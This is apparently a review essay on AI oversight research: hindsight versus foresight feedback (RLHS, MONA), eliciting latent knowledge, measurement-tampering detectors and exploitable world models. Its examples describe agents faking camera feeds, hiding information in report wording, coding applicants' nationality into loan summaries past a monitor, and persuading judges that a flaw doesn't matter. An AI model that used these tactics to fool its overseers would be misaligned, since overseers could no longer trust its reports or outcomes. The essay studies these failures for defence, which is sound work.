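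In RLHS, the judge sees the conversation as well as the outcome, so the agent can also influence the judge through what it says. The prompt for comparing two stores contains both conversations. A chatbot can't change a television's resolution, but it might persuade the customer that 8K doesn't matter. The customer could then learn that the television isn't 8K and still give a high rating. The theory rules out this case by assuming that the person's preferences don't change.

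### Later work on simulated consequences

Several later methods also score language models on simulated consequences, but they include the model's output in the simulation. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates how advice might affect society. A language model reads the user's request and the draft answer, then predicts events that could follow, events that could follow from those, and so on. It labels each event by likelihood, severity and how soon it would happen. For the most important events, it identifies groups who would be affected and describes their likely concerns. The model that wrote the draft then revises it using this feedback, and DPO can train that model to produce such revised answers directly.

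With Vicuna, an open chatbot, the rewritten answers beat those from three other methods in 92% to 95% of comparisons on one safety benchmark. On the hardest of three benchmarks, they won 52% to 61% and lost 25% to 31%. These comparisons measure the quality of the answers, not whether the predicted events would happen.

Sun and colleagues argue that the simulating model doesn't need good values, because it only predicts events and makes no decisions. But it reads the whole answer, so an answer full of reassurances might lead it to predict a better future. The chatbot has only a weak incentive to exploit this, because DPO trains it towards the rewritten answers. An algorithm that rewarded favourable predictions would push the chatbot to find whatever wording produced them.

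*CollabLLM* (2025) scores each reply by simulating how the conversation could continue and averaging the quality of the resulting conversations, given the user's goal. A clarifying question can therefore score highly even if it gives the user nothing useful straight away. The simulated user has to read the reply to respond to it, so this method can't use the separation that RLHS relies on. Simulating several turns ahead also won't correct for a simulated user that is easy to flatter.

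The danger is smaller when a computer can check the task's result. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) trains an agent in a text-based environment where each task has a definite goal. A world model predicts what the agent would see after each of several possible actions, including actions it didn't take. A second model, the critic, estimates the chance of success from each predicted result, and the agent learns from the differences between these estimates. This works only if the critic ranks the results correctly and the predictions preserve the differences between them.

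AI research provides another case, because researchers can check a prediction by running the experiment. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes two methods that use a language model to predict the results of proposed experiments. One, WMRL, rewards an agent based on these predictions and corrects them with a monotone mapping, which it fits to real results at every training step. An increasing mapping can correct predictions that are too high across the board, but it can't move a good proposal above a bad one that the model rated higher. The other method, LM2LM, runs a few of the top-rated proposals and adds their real results to the records from which the model makes its next predictions. This can change the order, and it tests the proposals that would do the most damage if they were overrated.

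## Predicted futures that only look good

A simulated outcome can mislead a judge even if every prediction in it is correct. The judge usually sees only part of what a model predicts, such as what a camera will show, and some disasters look fine on camera. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that choosing plans by their predicted observations is therefore unsafe unless the predictor also reports what it has inferred about events off camera. They call the problem of obtaining such reports eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), where latent knowledge means facts that a model has inferred but that don't appear in its output.

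### The SmartVault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with a huge number of sensors and actuators (devices that act on the world, such as motors and locks). Nobody knows how to operate all the actuators, so an AI does it. The AI's predictor is a learned model that takes recent camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge some of the predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. A planner then searches for the actions whose predicted video looks best.

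Suppose the planner compares three plans, with these invented probabilities:

| Plan | Chance that the video shows the diamond in place | Chance that the diamond is in place |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Lock the doors | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Put up a screen that shows the camera a film of the room | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The planner puts up the screen. The predictor is right about the video in all three cases, so the planner isn't exploiting an error. A more accurate predictor would rank the plans in the same order, and it might also reveal ways to fool the camera that a cruder one would not.

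The screen works like Ring and Orseau's delusion box, except that it deceives the people judging the video. Hibbard's remedy, scoring the state the model infers, would help only if the designers could identify the predictor's representation of the diamond.

Christiano and colleagues favour installing many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them. A capable enough planner might fool every sensor, and the designers would be competing with their own system. Another option is to reject plans that people can't understand, much as MONA does. Christiano and colleagues accept that this would avoid the risk, but they worry that dangerous planners may prove so effective that somebody builds them anyway.

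### What a reporter might learn

Predicting the footage in the third plan requires working out that the camera will be filming a screen. Christiano and colleagues propose adding a reporter, a second output of the predictor that uses the same computation to answer questions in ordinary language. If the reporter answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, people can reject the plan without knowing how the trick works. In the discussion of *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, Cotra added that the theft may involve technology beyond human understanding, as long as people can understand that the diamond is gone.

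The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases, where a weak AI operates the vault, any tampering is blatant, and people label only the questions they are sure about. The designers then hope the reporter will also answer truthfully about plans that nobody can understand.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The first, a direct translator, converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the point that holds the diamond and checks whether it is in the vault or in a robber's bag. The second, a human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from only the actions and the predicted video. When the planner puts up the screen, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that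 it is safe. If the reporter is a human simulator, the planner again gains by fooling people.

Suppose people label 10,000 training questions and get 20 wrong. The direct translator disagrees with those 20 labels and the human simulator disagrees with none, so training favours the simulator. If people get every answer right, both reporters match every label, so the labels can't be used to distinguish them.

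Harder training questions don't obviously solve this. To create them, one person could operate the vault and try to fool another, then label the result. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator uses flaw 9, while the observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer would be penalized for giving the same wrong answer. But a reporter that reasons in human terms more thoroughly than any observer would check all hundred flaws and answer correctly. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

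The designers could next use AI assistants to teach people more physics, so that people could label more cases. Christiano and colleagues reply that some knowledge may take less compute to acquire by training a predictor than by anything resembling human science. The predictor could then still contain knowledge that people and their assistants can't acquire with a similar amount of compute.

### An impossibility result

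Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of this argument into theorems, using causal influence diagrams. They call an answer y to a question about a variable Y honest if no other value y′ is more probable by the agent's own beliefs:

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o), for every possible y′

Here o is what the agent observes and P is its own model of the world. During training, however, an evaluator can reward only answers that match its own best guess. An agent that always gives that guess is an evaluation simulator, which generalises the human simulator to evaluators that may not be human.

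If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, an honest agent and an evaluation simulator both perform optimally in training, and a training method that doesn't favor one optimal agent over another may produce either. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that learns to label computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if all the labels are right, the agent may have learned to predict what the engineer would think, and it will then approve code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to find.

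The theorem shows that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest agent. It doesn't establish how likely training is to produce an evaluation simulator, and it doesn't rule out training methods that favour honest agents in some other way, such as by examining their internal workings. It also assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. If they don't, it may be unclear what counts as an honest answer.

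### Held-out sensors and answers that vary

Researchers have proposed many ways to favour the direct translator. In one, the designers install a second set of sensors that the AI never has to predict. People see both sets of readings before they label the training questions, so they may catch tampering that the original camera doesn't show.

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how adding sensors could fail. A better human simulator could predict every sensor's readings and work out what a person would conclude from them all. This may not take much more computation than before. The AI might find the extra sensors or guess where they are from the designers' past behaviour, and when in doubt it could include a possible sensor in its simulation. In an extreme case, no sensor would help because tiny machines could replace everything in the room with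 replicas and fake the result of any test, including the sound and yolk of a breaking egg.

Another proposal compares two situations that look the same on camera. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. The human simulator gives the same answer in both, but the direct translator gives different answers. Designers could therefore reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

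The counterexample in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. It works out which situations a person would consider possible given the video, then picks one at random. Suppose that 1,000 plans have equally reassuring videos, that the diamond is gone in 50 of them, and that a person who knew only this would put the chance of theft at 5%. The direct translator answers "gone" for the 50 real thefts. The random reporter also answers "gone" about 50 times, but on average only two or three of those are real thefts. Because the two reporters' answers vary about equally, a reward for variation would score them about the same.

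The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in a contest in early 2022 and awarded 32 prizes. One of the better ideas was to reward a reporter's answers only if they help another AI with some task, such as working out the predictor's internal state. Random answers are hard to use for that. But a reporter could hide information in the wording of its answers, or in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Designers can block the simplest of these codes, and the center conceded that it needed an additional pessimistic assumption to defeat the improved proposal.

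### Possible failures and likely ones

All of these counterexamples come from a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it could fail. The builder loses unless the situation turns out to be implausible. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* includes the caveat "I'm only claiming that these failures are possible" and does not estimate how probable they are.

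Christiano and colleagues adopt these rules because they fear that methods that work for AI at human level could break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to invent new ones. They also find it faster to reason about simple imagined cases than to wait for experiments. This is a good way to look for a method that will never need replacing, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a particular reporter, trained on a particular predictor, will be honest.

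That probably depends on which reporter is easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor already models the scene. But if the predictor's concepts are very unlike human ones, translating them could take more computation than imitating a person who watches a video. Nobody can settle this by argument alone, so researchers have built test cases where they know the truth but hide it from the training method.

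### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four such test sets. Each example has several measurements of whether an event happened. The measurements are always right in trusted examples, but some untrusted examples are fake positives, meaning every measurement is positive even though the event didn't happen. A detector has to tell fake positives from real ones without any labels for what happened in the untrusted examples.

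One test set is a miniature SmartVault written in Python. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it, and short pieces of code act as a protector and a robber. Three measurements check the shine and hardness of the contents and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, and the protector's code has already rigged the other two measurements. One in five of the untrusted training examples with three positive measurements is fake.

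Roger and colleagues scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random real positive gets a higher score than a random fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Their most successful method learns from failed tampering. If a vault's contents pass the hardness test but fail the other two, something odd has probably happened. The method trains a probe, a simple classifier on a language model's internal activations, to separate examples whose measurements disagree from trusted examples whose measurements agree. It then applies the probe to examples whose measurements are all positive, in the hope that successful tampering leaves similar marks in the activations.

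This method scored 0.95 on the vault and 0.86 on a set of stories in which an AI must reach a profit target and may deceive the auditors. It did worse on a set about edited texts. The set about whether programs are correct is the closest of the four to a problem developers already have, and no method came close there to a probe trained on the true answers. Neither the text set nor the program set contains failed tampering that leaves strong evidence.

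In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), the same probe scored 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories. Daniels and colleagues advise against treating the gain as progress, because they suspect it comes from small differences in how they trained the underlying model.

Their own method, ACE, takes a more direct approach to the problem of two reporters that fit the same data. It trains two classifiers that both match the trusted labels but confidently disagree on some of the untrusted examples. Ideally, one learns whether the measurements are positive and the other learns whether the diamond is there. Tampering here only makes a bad outcome look good, so the designers can trust whichever classifier is more pessimistic. ACE scored within 0.01 of the probe on the vault and well above the simple baselines on the stories, although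 it never saw the measurements for the untrusted examples. It could therefore be useful against an agent too skilled to leave failed attempts behind. Its weakness is that the two classifiers may disagree about something irrelevant.

These scores suggest that small language models, at least, often contain information about the truth that is fairly easy to extract. But the examples were fixed in advance, and no planner was searching for ones that the detector would miss. At an AUROC of 0.985, a random fake outscores a random real success 1.5% of the time. A planner choosing among 1,000 such fakes would find, on average, 15 that scored higher than a randomly chosen real success.

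Detectors also don't transfer reliably between problems. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried a wide range of methods for flagging unusual internal activity in models with implanted quirks. Some methods worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be good enough when little is at stake.

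### Reporters for language models

Researchers have since built reporters that answer open questions. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one test, the oracle must name a secret word that the other model hints at but never states.

An oracle can still omit what is in the activations it reads, or describe it only vaguely. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the oracle can put it into words, and finds that oracles miss particular concepts. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites safety tests in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. *MechELK* (2026) addresses narrower yes-or-no questions by combining several tools for analysing a model's internals.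 It reports a 13.8% improvement over an earlier probe at detecting models that only pretend to share their developers' goals.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to avoid the human simulator without reading activations. During training, the method tells the model how good each evaluator is, using evaluators of varying quality. In deployment, it asks for the answer an ideal evaluator would accept. Because training includes no ideal evaluator, the model might instead learn to simulate a very careful human.

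The strongest recent results come from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which trains a reporter that resembles the one Christiano and colleagues described. This reporter, called the observer, is a role added to the chatbot Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same network as the chatbot's usual role, the assistant, and training rewards it only for accurate answers about the assistant. Some questions ask what the assistant will do next, and the researchers get the correct answers by sampling five of the assistant's replies. Others ask about a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, which the observer must infer from a reply.

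The researchers then tested whether the observer could detect flattery, lies, reward hacking and other misbehaviour, none of which was part of its training. The scores are averages over five evaluations.

| Who judges the assistant's behaviour | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The observer | 0.907 |
| The assistant, after general training in honesty | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model that reads the conversation | 0.828 |
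| An activation oracle | 0.796 |
| The original assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |
| Two larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row suggests that the observer benefits from sharing the assistant's network, because larger models learned much less from the same questions. When the observer reasoned in writing before answering, its average fell to 0.823, about the same as the outside model's under the same conditions. The experiment covers only one chatbot, and the reward-hacking evaluation has only 40 cases.

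It also leaves the SmartVault question open. The researchers could check every training answer against what the assistant did, so the observer may have learned only to predict the assistant's behaviour. Nobody asked it about events in the world that the assistant knew of and the researchers didn't. Those are the questions that a direct translator and a human simulator would answer differently.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* recommends against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, since the assistant could learn to evade the observer. In the SmartVault, the predictor and reporter could stay fixed while the planner searches, so the search wouldn't train the reporter to give false answers. But if the planner discards every plan the reporter flags, the remaining plans will include both honest ones and ones with tampering that the reporter missed. If the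 tampered plans produce better-looking videos, as the plan with the screen does, the planner will choose one of them.

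## Should the reward depend on what actually happens?

The SmartVault's planner goes wrong because people reward it for results that look good. Farquhar and colleagues distrust rewards based on results for a similar reason, so MONA's overseers judge each action before they know its outcome. Liang and colleagues instead want evaluators to see an outcome, even if only a simulated one, before they judge.

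### What each side distrusts

Liang and colleagues distrust forecasts because a chatbot can shape the beliefs behind them. They trust judgements of outcomes more, and prove that a judge who sees far enough ahead will choose between two outcomes almost as if they had seen everything that follows. The theorem assumes that the judge is more likely to choose the better outcome, and that this likelihood rises with how much better it is. This allows for random mistakes, but not for a judge who systematically mistakes bad outcomes for good ones.

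MONA's designers doubt that people will always judge outcomes well. Lindner told Filan that when a long series of steps leads into situations people don't understand, they may trust the numerical reward more than their own understanding. In those situations, showing people the outcome would not help much.

Farquhar and colleagues see hindsight feedback as a remedy for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), one of the single-step hacks that MONA can't fix. But for future systems with superhuman abilities, they think it is safer to keep foresight feedback and address single-step hacks in other ways, such as scalable oversight (methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided).

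The two methods guard against different mistakes. Seeing the television at home corrects a buyer who wrongly expected 8K resolution, but it doesn't help a buyer who can't tell 8K from 4K.

Judging by foresight can also reinforce harmful long-term plans, even when training rewards each step separately. Filan raised this objection, which the researcher Richard Ngo had made in 2020. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and a judge reads the first paragraph and imagines the rest. The finished book would be propaganda for AI, but the judge approves anyway, perhaps because the propaganda would win them over, or because they notice only that the book would sell. Training then rewards the first step of the harmful plan.

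The objection shows that one-step training doesn't prevent an agent from causing harm over several steps, although the plan still has to appeal to the judge in advance.

### Approval from a frozen decision-maker

Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval is given only after a result. They used the loan task, in which an agent summarises an application without giving the applicant's nationality, then decides using only the summary. This time, they gave each summary to a frozen language model, one that training left unchanged, and used the reward for that model's decision as the approval. They still trained each of the agent's steps only on that step's reward.

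The hack returned when the agent quickly learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which made the frozen model's decisions depend on nationality.

This can be subtle, as summaries from an agent with ordinary training show. One applicant earned $61,468 a year, spent $61,113 and wanted to borrow $5,000. The agent wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio when the application listed her as Welsh, but warned that she had very little money left over when it listed her as English. Neither summary mentioned her nationality.

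Freezing the decision-maker prevents the two models from developing a private code, because a frozen model can't learn to read one. But the agent can still learn how the frozen model reacts to ordinary language. For example, if a worried tone makes the frozen model more likely to refuse a loan, the agent can use that tone to get a refusal.

For example, suppose an English applicant earns much more than she spends. In the invented data, nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, which for her is rejection. Approval, the average reward for a decision, is 1 for rejecting her and −1 for accepting her. The probabilities below are also invented.

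| Summary | Chance that the frozen model rejects her | Approval based on the decision | Penalty from the nationality monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Gloomy | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |

Approval based on the decision scores the gloomy summary a full point higher, while the monitor scores the summaries equally. Approval now depends on a later result, which violates the conditions of MONA's theorem. If the summary can sway the later decision and the result comes back as reward, the agent has a reason to influence that decision, whether it is made by a frozen model, a person or the agent itself.

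In a related test, Farquhar and colleagues gave a frozen model the summaries from an agent in ordinary training and compared the rewards for the two models' decisions. Early in training, the agent's decisions earned only slightly more reward, so its hack needed little cooperation between the summary and decision steps. The gap later grew, and they conclude that the agent had learned to decode its own hints, which made the frozen model perform somewhat worse.

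This measure of cooperation is imperfect. The MONA agent ignored nationality, but its lead was still about half of its own reward because training had made it better at loan decisions. Some of the ordinary agent's growing lead may also have come from better loan decisions.

Farquhar and colleagues call the early hack "single-step" and compare it to the one that exploited the frozen decision-maker. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe that experiment as a return of multi-step hacking. Both descriptions make sense. The hack needs a summary and a decision, but because the overseer waits for the decision before rewarding the summary, the agent earns the whole reward with the summary alone.

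The experiment is good evidence that one-step training can't prevent such hacks when approval depends on later results. It is weaker evidence against hindsight in general, because the judge scored the results wrongly. If the scores had depended on whether the applicant could afford the loan, the gloomy summary would have scored badly. In the shop experiments by Liang and colleagues, by contrast, the buyer learned whether the product met the stated requirement, which was a reasonable measure of success.

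The experiment also doesn't show that foresight gave the agent useful guidance. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results hardly changed. They suspect the model was already unlikely to mention nationality before this training. The experiment therefore compared approval that taught the agent very little with approval that taught it the wrong thing.

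### From pure forecast to realised result

Overseers can rely on outcomes to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. They generally expect that the more approval depends on outcomes, the more reward an agent will earn, but also the more strategies it will find that people can't understand.

| How the overseer decides on approval | What the agent may be able to exploit |
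|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task personally | Mistakes in the overseer's own plan |
| Estimates how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next | Mistakes about where the action will lead |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the forecaster foresees but doesn't report |
| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result | Hacks that the overseer can be nudged into completing unknowingly |
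| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator, then judges the result | Hacks that work in the simulator |
| Has the agent finish the task in reality and passes back the final reward | Every hack open to ordinary reinforcement learning |

The frozen decision-maker belongs in the fourth row, where it stands in for the overseer. The agent nudges it towards a decision, and the decision-maker unintentionally completes the hack. Using a person instead would rule out only the hacks that person is very unlikely to complete.

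RLHS is also closest to the fourth row, although the buyer, not the overseer, finishes the task. The purpose of advice is to nudge the buyer, so a designer can't simply forbid it. In the 8K example, the nudge is safe because a purchase that doesn't meet the buyer's needs gets a low score in hindsight. This protection fails if the buyer would be happy with a bad purchase.

Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve as world models become more accurate, because judges will see more realistic consequences. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the agent finishes the task in a perfect simulator, its incentives are similar to those in ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect simulator can be safer in one respect, because the agent gains nothing from a real-world loophole that the simulator leaves out.

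Both could be right, because a more accurate simulator would be better at exposing a false claim about a television but would also reproduce more of the ways to make a bad result look good. Which effect is larger depends on the task. MONA's designers worry most about long, multi-stage tasks. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture cause and effect in such tasks, and suggest simulations that adapt as events unfold.

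### Learning the overseer's forecast

MONA's success in Camera Dropbox relied on forecasts from a policy that already did the task perfectly. Heath replaced those forecasts with approval from simple learned models.

One model estimates the probability that an action belongs to an attempt that ends as intended, and another estimates the probability that it belongs to a hack. Approval is the first probability minus the second, so an action with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 earns 0.5. Approval is still a forecast, because the models are trained on earlier attempts and the score doesn't depend on how the current one ends. But if designers kept retraining the models on the agent's latest attempts, the agent's results would begin to affect its later approval.

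Heath varied the amount of data for these models, the planning horizon, the training length and the calibration. Calibration adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often events occur. The best result came from a calibrated model with 512 examples and a one-step horizon.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1,000,000 |
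| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% | About 1,000,000 |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

For the first two rows, Heath checked the released data and re-ran a simpler version of the experiment that doesn't use a neural network, but did not repeat the million-step runs. Those rows therefore confirm the published record but aren't an independent replication.

The 0% for learned approval is very weak evidence of safety. An attempt can last up to 50 steps, so 1,536 steps allow only about 31 full-length attempts. In about 88% of its test attempts, the agent neither did the task as intended nor hacked. Its average return of −0.363 is consistent with this, because an attempt that delivers nothing and runs out of time scores −0.5. An agent that can rarely push one box into the hole is unlikely to have learned the hack, which requires blocking a camera and then pushing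 in two.

A fairer comparison would stop ordinary training after the same 1,536 steps. If the resulting agent also hacked 0% of the time, the lack of hacking couldn't be credited to the learned approval. Most settings had only one training run, so luck may have influenced which setting did best.

Heath acknowledges these limits and asks whether the approval prevented hacking or was too weak to teach the agent anything. Much longer runs might lead to competent behaviour or to hacking. The agent's low competence isn't strong evidence against learned approval either, since it might have become competent in a million-step run.

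Even a successful long run would not show that the approach works in the cases MONA is meant for, where the overseer can't recognise hacks in advance. One of the two models learns from examples of hacking, so someone has to identify hacks before training starts. Heath also did not test approval based on simulated outcomes, which is where the two sides disagree most.

### How far the two sides disagree

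For a chatbot that gives one answer, they disagree less than it seems. In the shop example, a MONA overseer could read the product listing before rating the advice without breaking the ban on outcomes, because the listing isn't a consequence of the advice. The overseer would still have to predict what the buyer would do, but would no longer have to rely on the chatbot's claim about the television's resolution.

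A judge who sees the outcome and a foresight overseer disagree more when an agent acts several times before anyone sees the result. Suppose the shop's only suitable television is cheaper elsewhere. The chatbot tells the buyer not to bother comparing prices, then sells them the set. The buyer is happy with it and never learns about the lower price. A judge who sees only this outcome will approve of both steps. A foresight overseer has no obvious reason to approve of discouraging a price comparison, whether or not they guess what comes next.

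| What the chatbot does | Foresight feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claims that a set has 8K | Rewards it if the overseer believes the claim | Penalises it when the judge learns the true resolution |
| Discourages price comparisons, then sells an overpriced set | Gives the first step little approval unless the overseer sees a benefit in it | Rewards both steps if the judge never learns about the lower price |
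| Persuades the judge that 8K doesn't matter, then sells a 4K set | Rewards it if the judge is persuaded before rating | Rewards it if the judge remains persuaded |

Neither method reliably handles the last row, because the chatbot has changed the standard that the judge applies. A judge who was shown other shops' prices would object to the overpriced set. But the designers have to know which facts to show, and that becomes harder as the agent's strategies become less familiar.

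On present evidence, hindsight is better when the agent won't act again before the outcome and the judge can check what matters, while foresight is better for the early steps of a long task, especially if a bad result could be mistaken for a good one. The disagreement over superhuman systems is unresolved, because Liang and colleagues studied advice whose results were easy to check, whereas Farquhar and colleagues built tasks in which the reward for the result was wrong.

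### A task that allows both kinds of hack

Researchers could test the methods against each other in a two-turn version of the shop. The buyer first asks whether to compare prices elsewhere, then asks which set has 8K. Some shops stock no 8K set, so a false claim would earn a good immediate rating. Others stock only an overpriced one, so discouraging comparisons would earn a good rating later. The researchers would know every price and feature, and could measure how well each buyer was served without using that measure in training.

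Experiments should separately vary whether the judge rates the advice before or after seeing a simulated outcome and whether each turn trains only on its own rating or also on later ones. Otherwise, a difference between the methods could come from short-sighted training instead of from whether the judge saw the outcome. Experiments should also vary whether the judge ever learns other shops' prices. Training should continue until ordinary agents have learned both hacks, because agents that can't yet hack could otherwise be mistaken for safe ones.

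Farquhar and colleagues' argument implies that judging after the outcome will teach the chatbot to discourage comparisons, even if each turn trains only on its own rating. Liang and colleagues' argument implies that judging before the outcome will leave more false claims about resolution. If both are right, designers should judge early turns before the outcome is known and check factual claims before rewarding the final answer. If judging after the outcome prevents both hacks even when the judge never learns the other prices, the case for keeping outcomes out of approval will be much weaker.

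## Do forecasts stay accurate when an agent optimises against them?

Foresight and hindsight feedback both depend on a forecast. Training selects behaviour with a high forecast, so a forecaster can be accurate about ordinary behaviour and still be badly wrong about the behaviour that training selects. The clearest evidence comes from world models, because researchers can run the same policy in the model and in reality and compare the results.

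### Exploitation and hacking as reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, published in May 2026, defines model exploitation by comparing two policies. Let T be the true dynamics of an environment, meaning the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and let T′ be a world model's version of them. J(π, T) is the value of the policy π, the total discounted reward it earns on average when the dynamics are T. The world model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

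J(π, T) > J(π′, T) and J(π′, T′) > J(π, T′)

In other words, π is better in reality and π′ is better in the model.

The definition adapts one that Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They keep the dynamics fixed and compare two reward functions, which are hackable if one ranks π above π′ and the other ranks π′ above π. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot earns 1 for the attic only, it scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer those two rooms clean. If it earns 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, it may leave the kitchen dirty, but it never scores more for a result that the owner likes less.

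As with the shop's ratings, only how the model ranks the policies matters. Doubling the predicted value of every policy is harmless because the ranking stays the same, but an error of a thousandth may be exploitable if it changes the ranking.

### Why almost every imperfect model is exploitable

A world model is unexploitable if it is trivial, giving every policy the same value, or equivalent to reality, ranking all policies in the correct order. The main theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that if neither the model nor reality is trivial and the two are not equivalent, the model is exploitable whenever the set of policies is rich enough. The set must contain at least one policy along with all the policies that differ from it by small changes in action probabilities.

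The proof compares gradients, which measure how a policy's value responds to small changes in the policy. Suppose a delivery robot's policy has two adjustable probabilities, x for taking a short cut and y for slowing down at corners. These invented numbers show how fast the value rises as each probability increases.

| | Gain per unit of x | Gain per unit of y |
|---|---|---|
| In reality | 1 | 2 |
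| In the world model | 2 | 1 |

The value in the model correctly rises when either probability increases on its own, but the model has the wrong trade-off between them. If training raises x by 0.01 and lowers y by 0.01, the value rises by 0.01 in the model and falls by 0.01 in reality, so the old and new policies are a reversed pair.

The same argument works whenever the two gradients point in different directions, because some small change then raises one value and lowers the other. If the gradients point in the same direction throughout a small region, no such change exists there. But the value of a policy is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so gradients that point in the same direction throughout one region must do so everywhere, which makes the model equivalent to reality.

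Skalse and colleagues had already proved the corresponding theorem for reward functions. Their proof relied on value being linear in reward, but value is not linear in the dynamics. The gradient argument applies to both reward functions and dynamics.

The theorem still holds if designers consider only good policies, meaning all those within any fixed distance of the best one, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. For a short, fixed list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that a designer can nearly always find a reward function that differs from the true one in a meaningful way without being hackable. World models have no equivalent guarantee, and nobody has found a general condition for when a safe world model exists.

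The theorem covers reversals of any size, including ranking a policy worth 9.999 above one worth 10. It shows only that a reversed pair exists, not that training will move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

### How far ahead an agent can safely plan

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance, ε, to separate serious reversals from negligible ones. A model is ε-exploitable only if one policy is better than another by more than ε in reality but worse by more than ε according to the model.

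Whether this can happen depends on the model's error and on how far ahead the agent looks. The error, δ, is the most by which the model misjudges the probability of any set of next states, after any action in any state. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so a discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε is possible as long as the effective horizon is at most

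H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For a tolerance of 1, the effective horizon simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ steps, where δ is the model error. An error of 0.01 allows 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model with one-hundredth of the error.

The formula comes from a limit on how much a model can misjudge a single policy. With an effective horizon of h, that limit is

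B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

With h = 11 and δ = 0.01, B is 11 − 11/1.1, which is exactly 1. A reversal larger than 1 would require one policy to be better by more than 1 in reality, but worse by more than 1 in the model's predictions. The model's errors on the two policies would then add up to more than 2, so at least one error would exceed 1, which the limit rules out.

No better formula is possible without further assumptions, as this example shows. An agent earns 1 at every step until it falls into a pit, after which it earns nothing. One of its two buttons is safe, and the other has a 1% chance of dropping it into the pit with each press. With an effective horizon of 11, always pressing the safe button is worth 11 and always pressing the risky one is worth 10. The model swaps the two buttons, so it also swaps these values, and the reversal is exactly 1.

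With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same 1% error, B rises to 49.7, almost half the highest possible total of 100. A small error in each step can therefore allow a large error in the forecast for a long plan.

### An agent that looks one step ahead

For a myopic agent (γ = 0), a policy's value is the average of R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s, over the starting states and the actions the policy chooses in them. This calculation doesn't use the dynamics, so every world model gives the same ranking of policies and exploitation is impossible.

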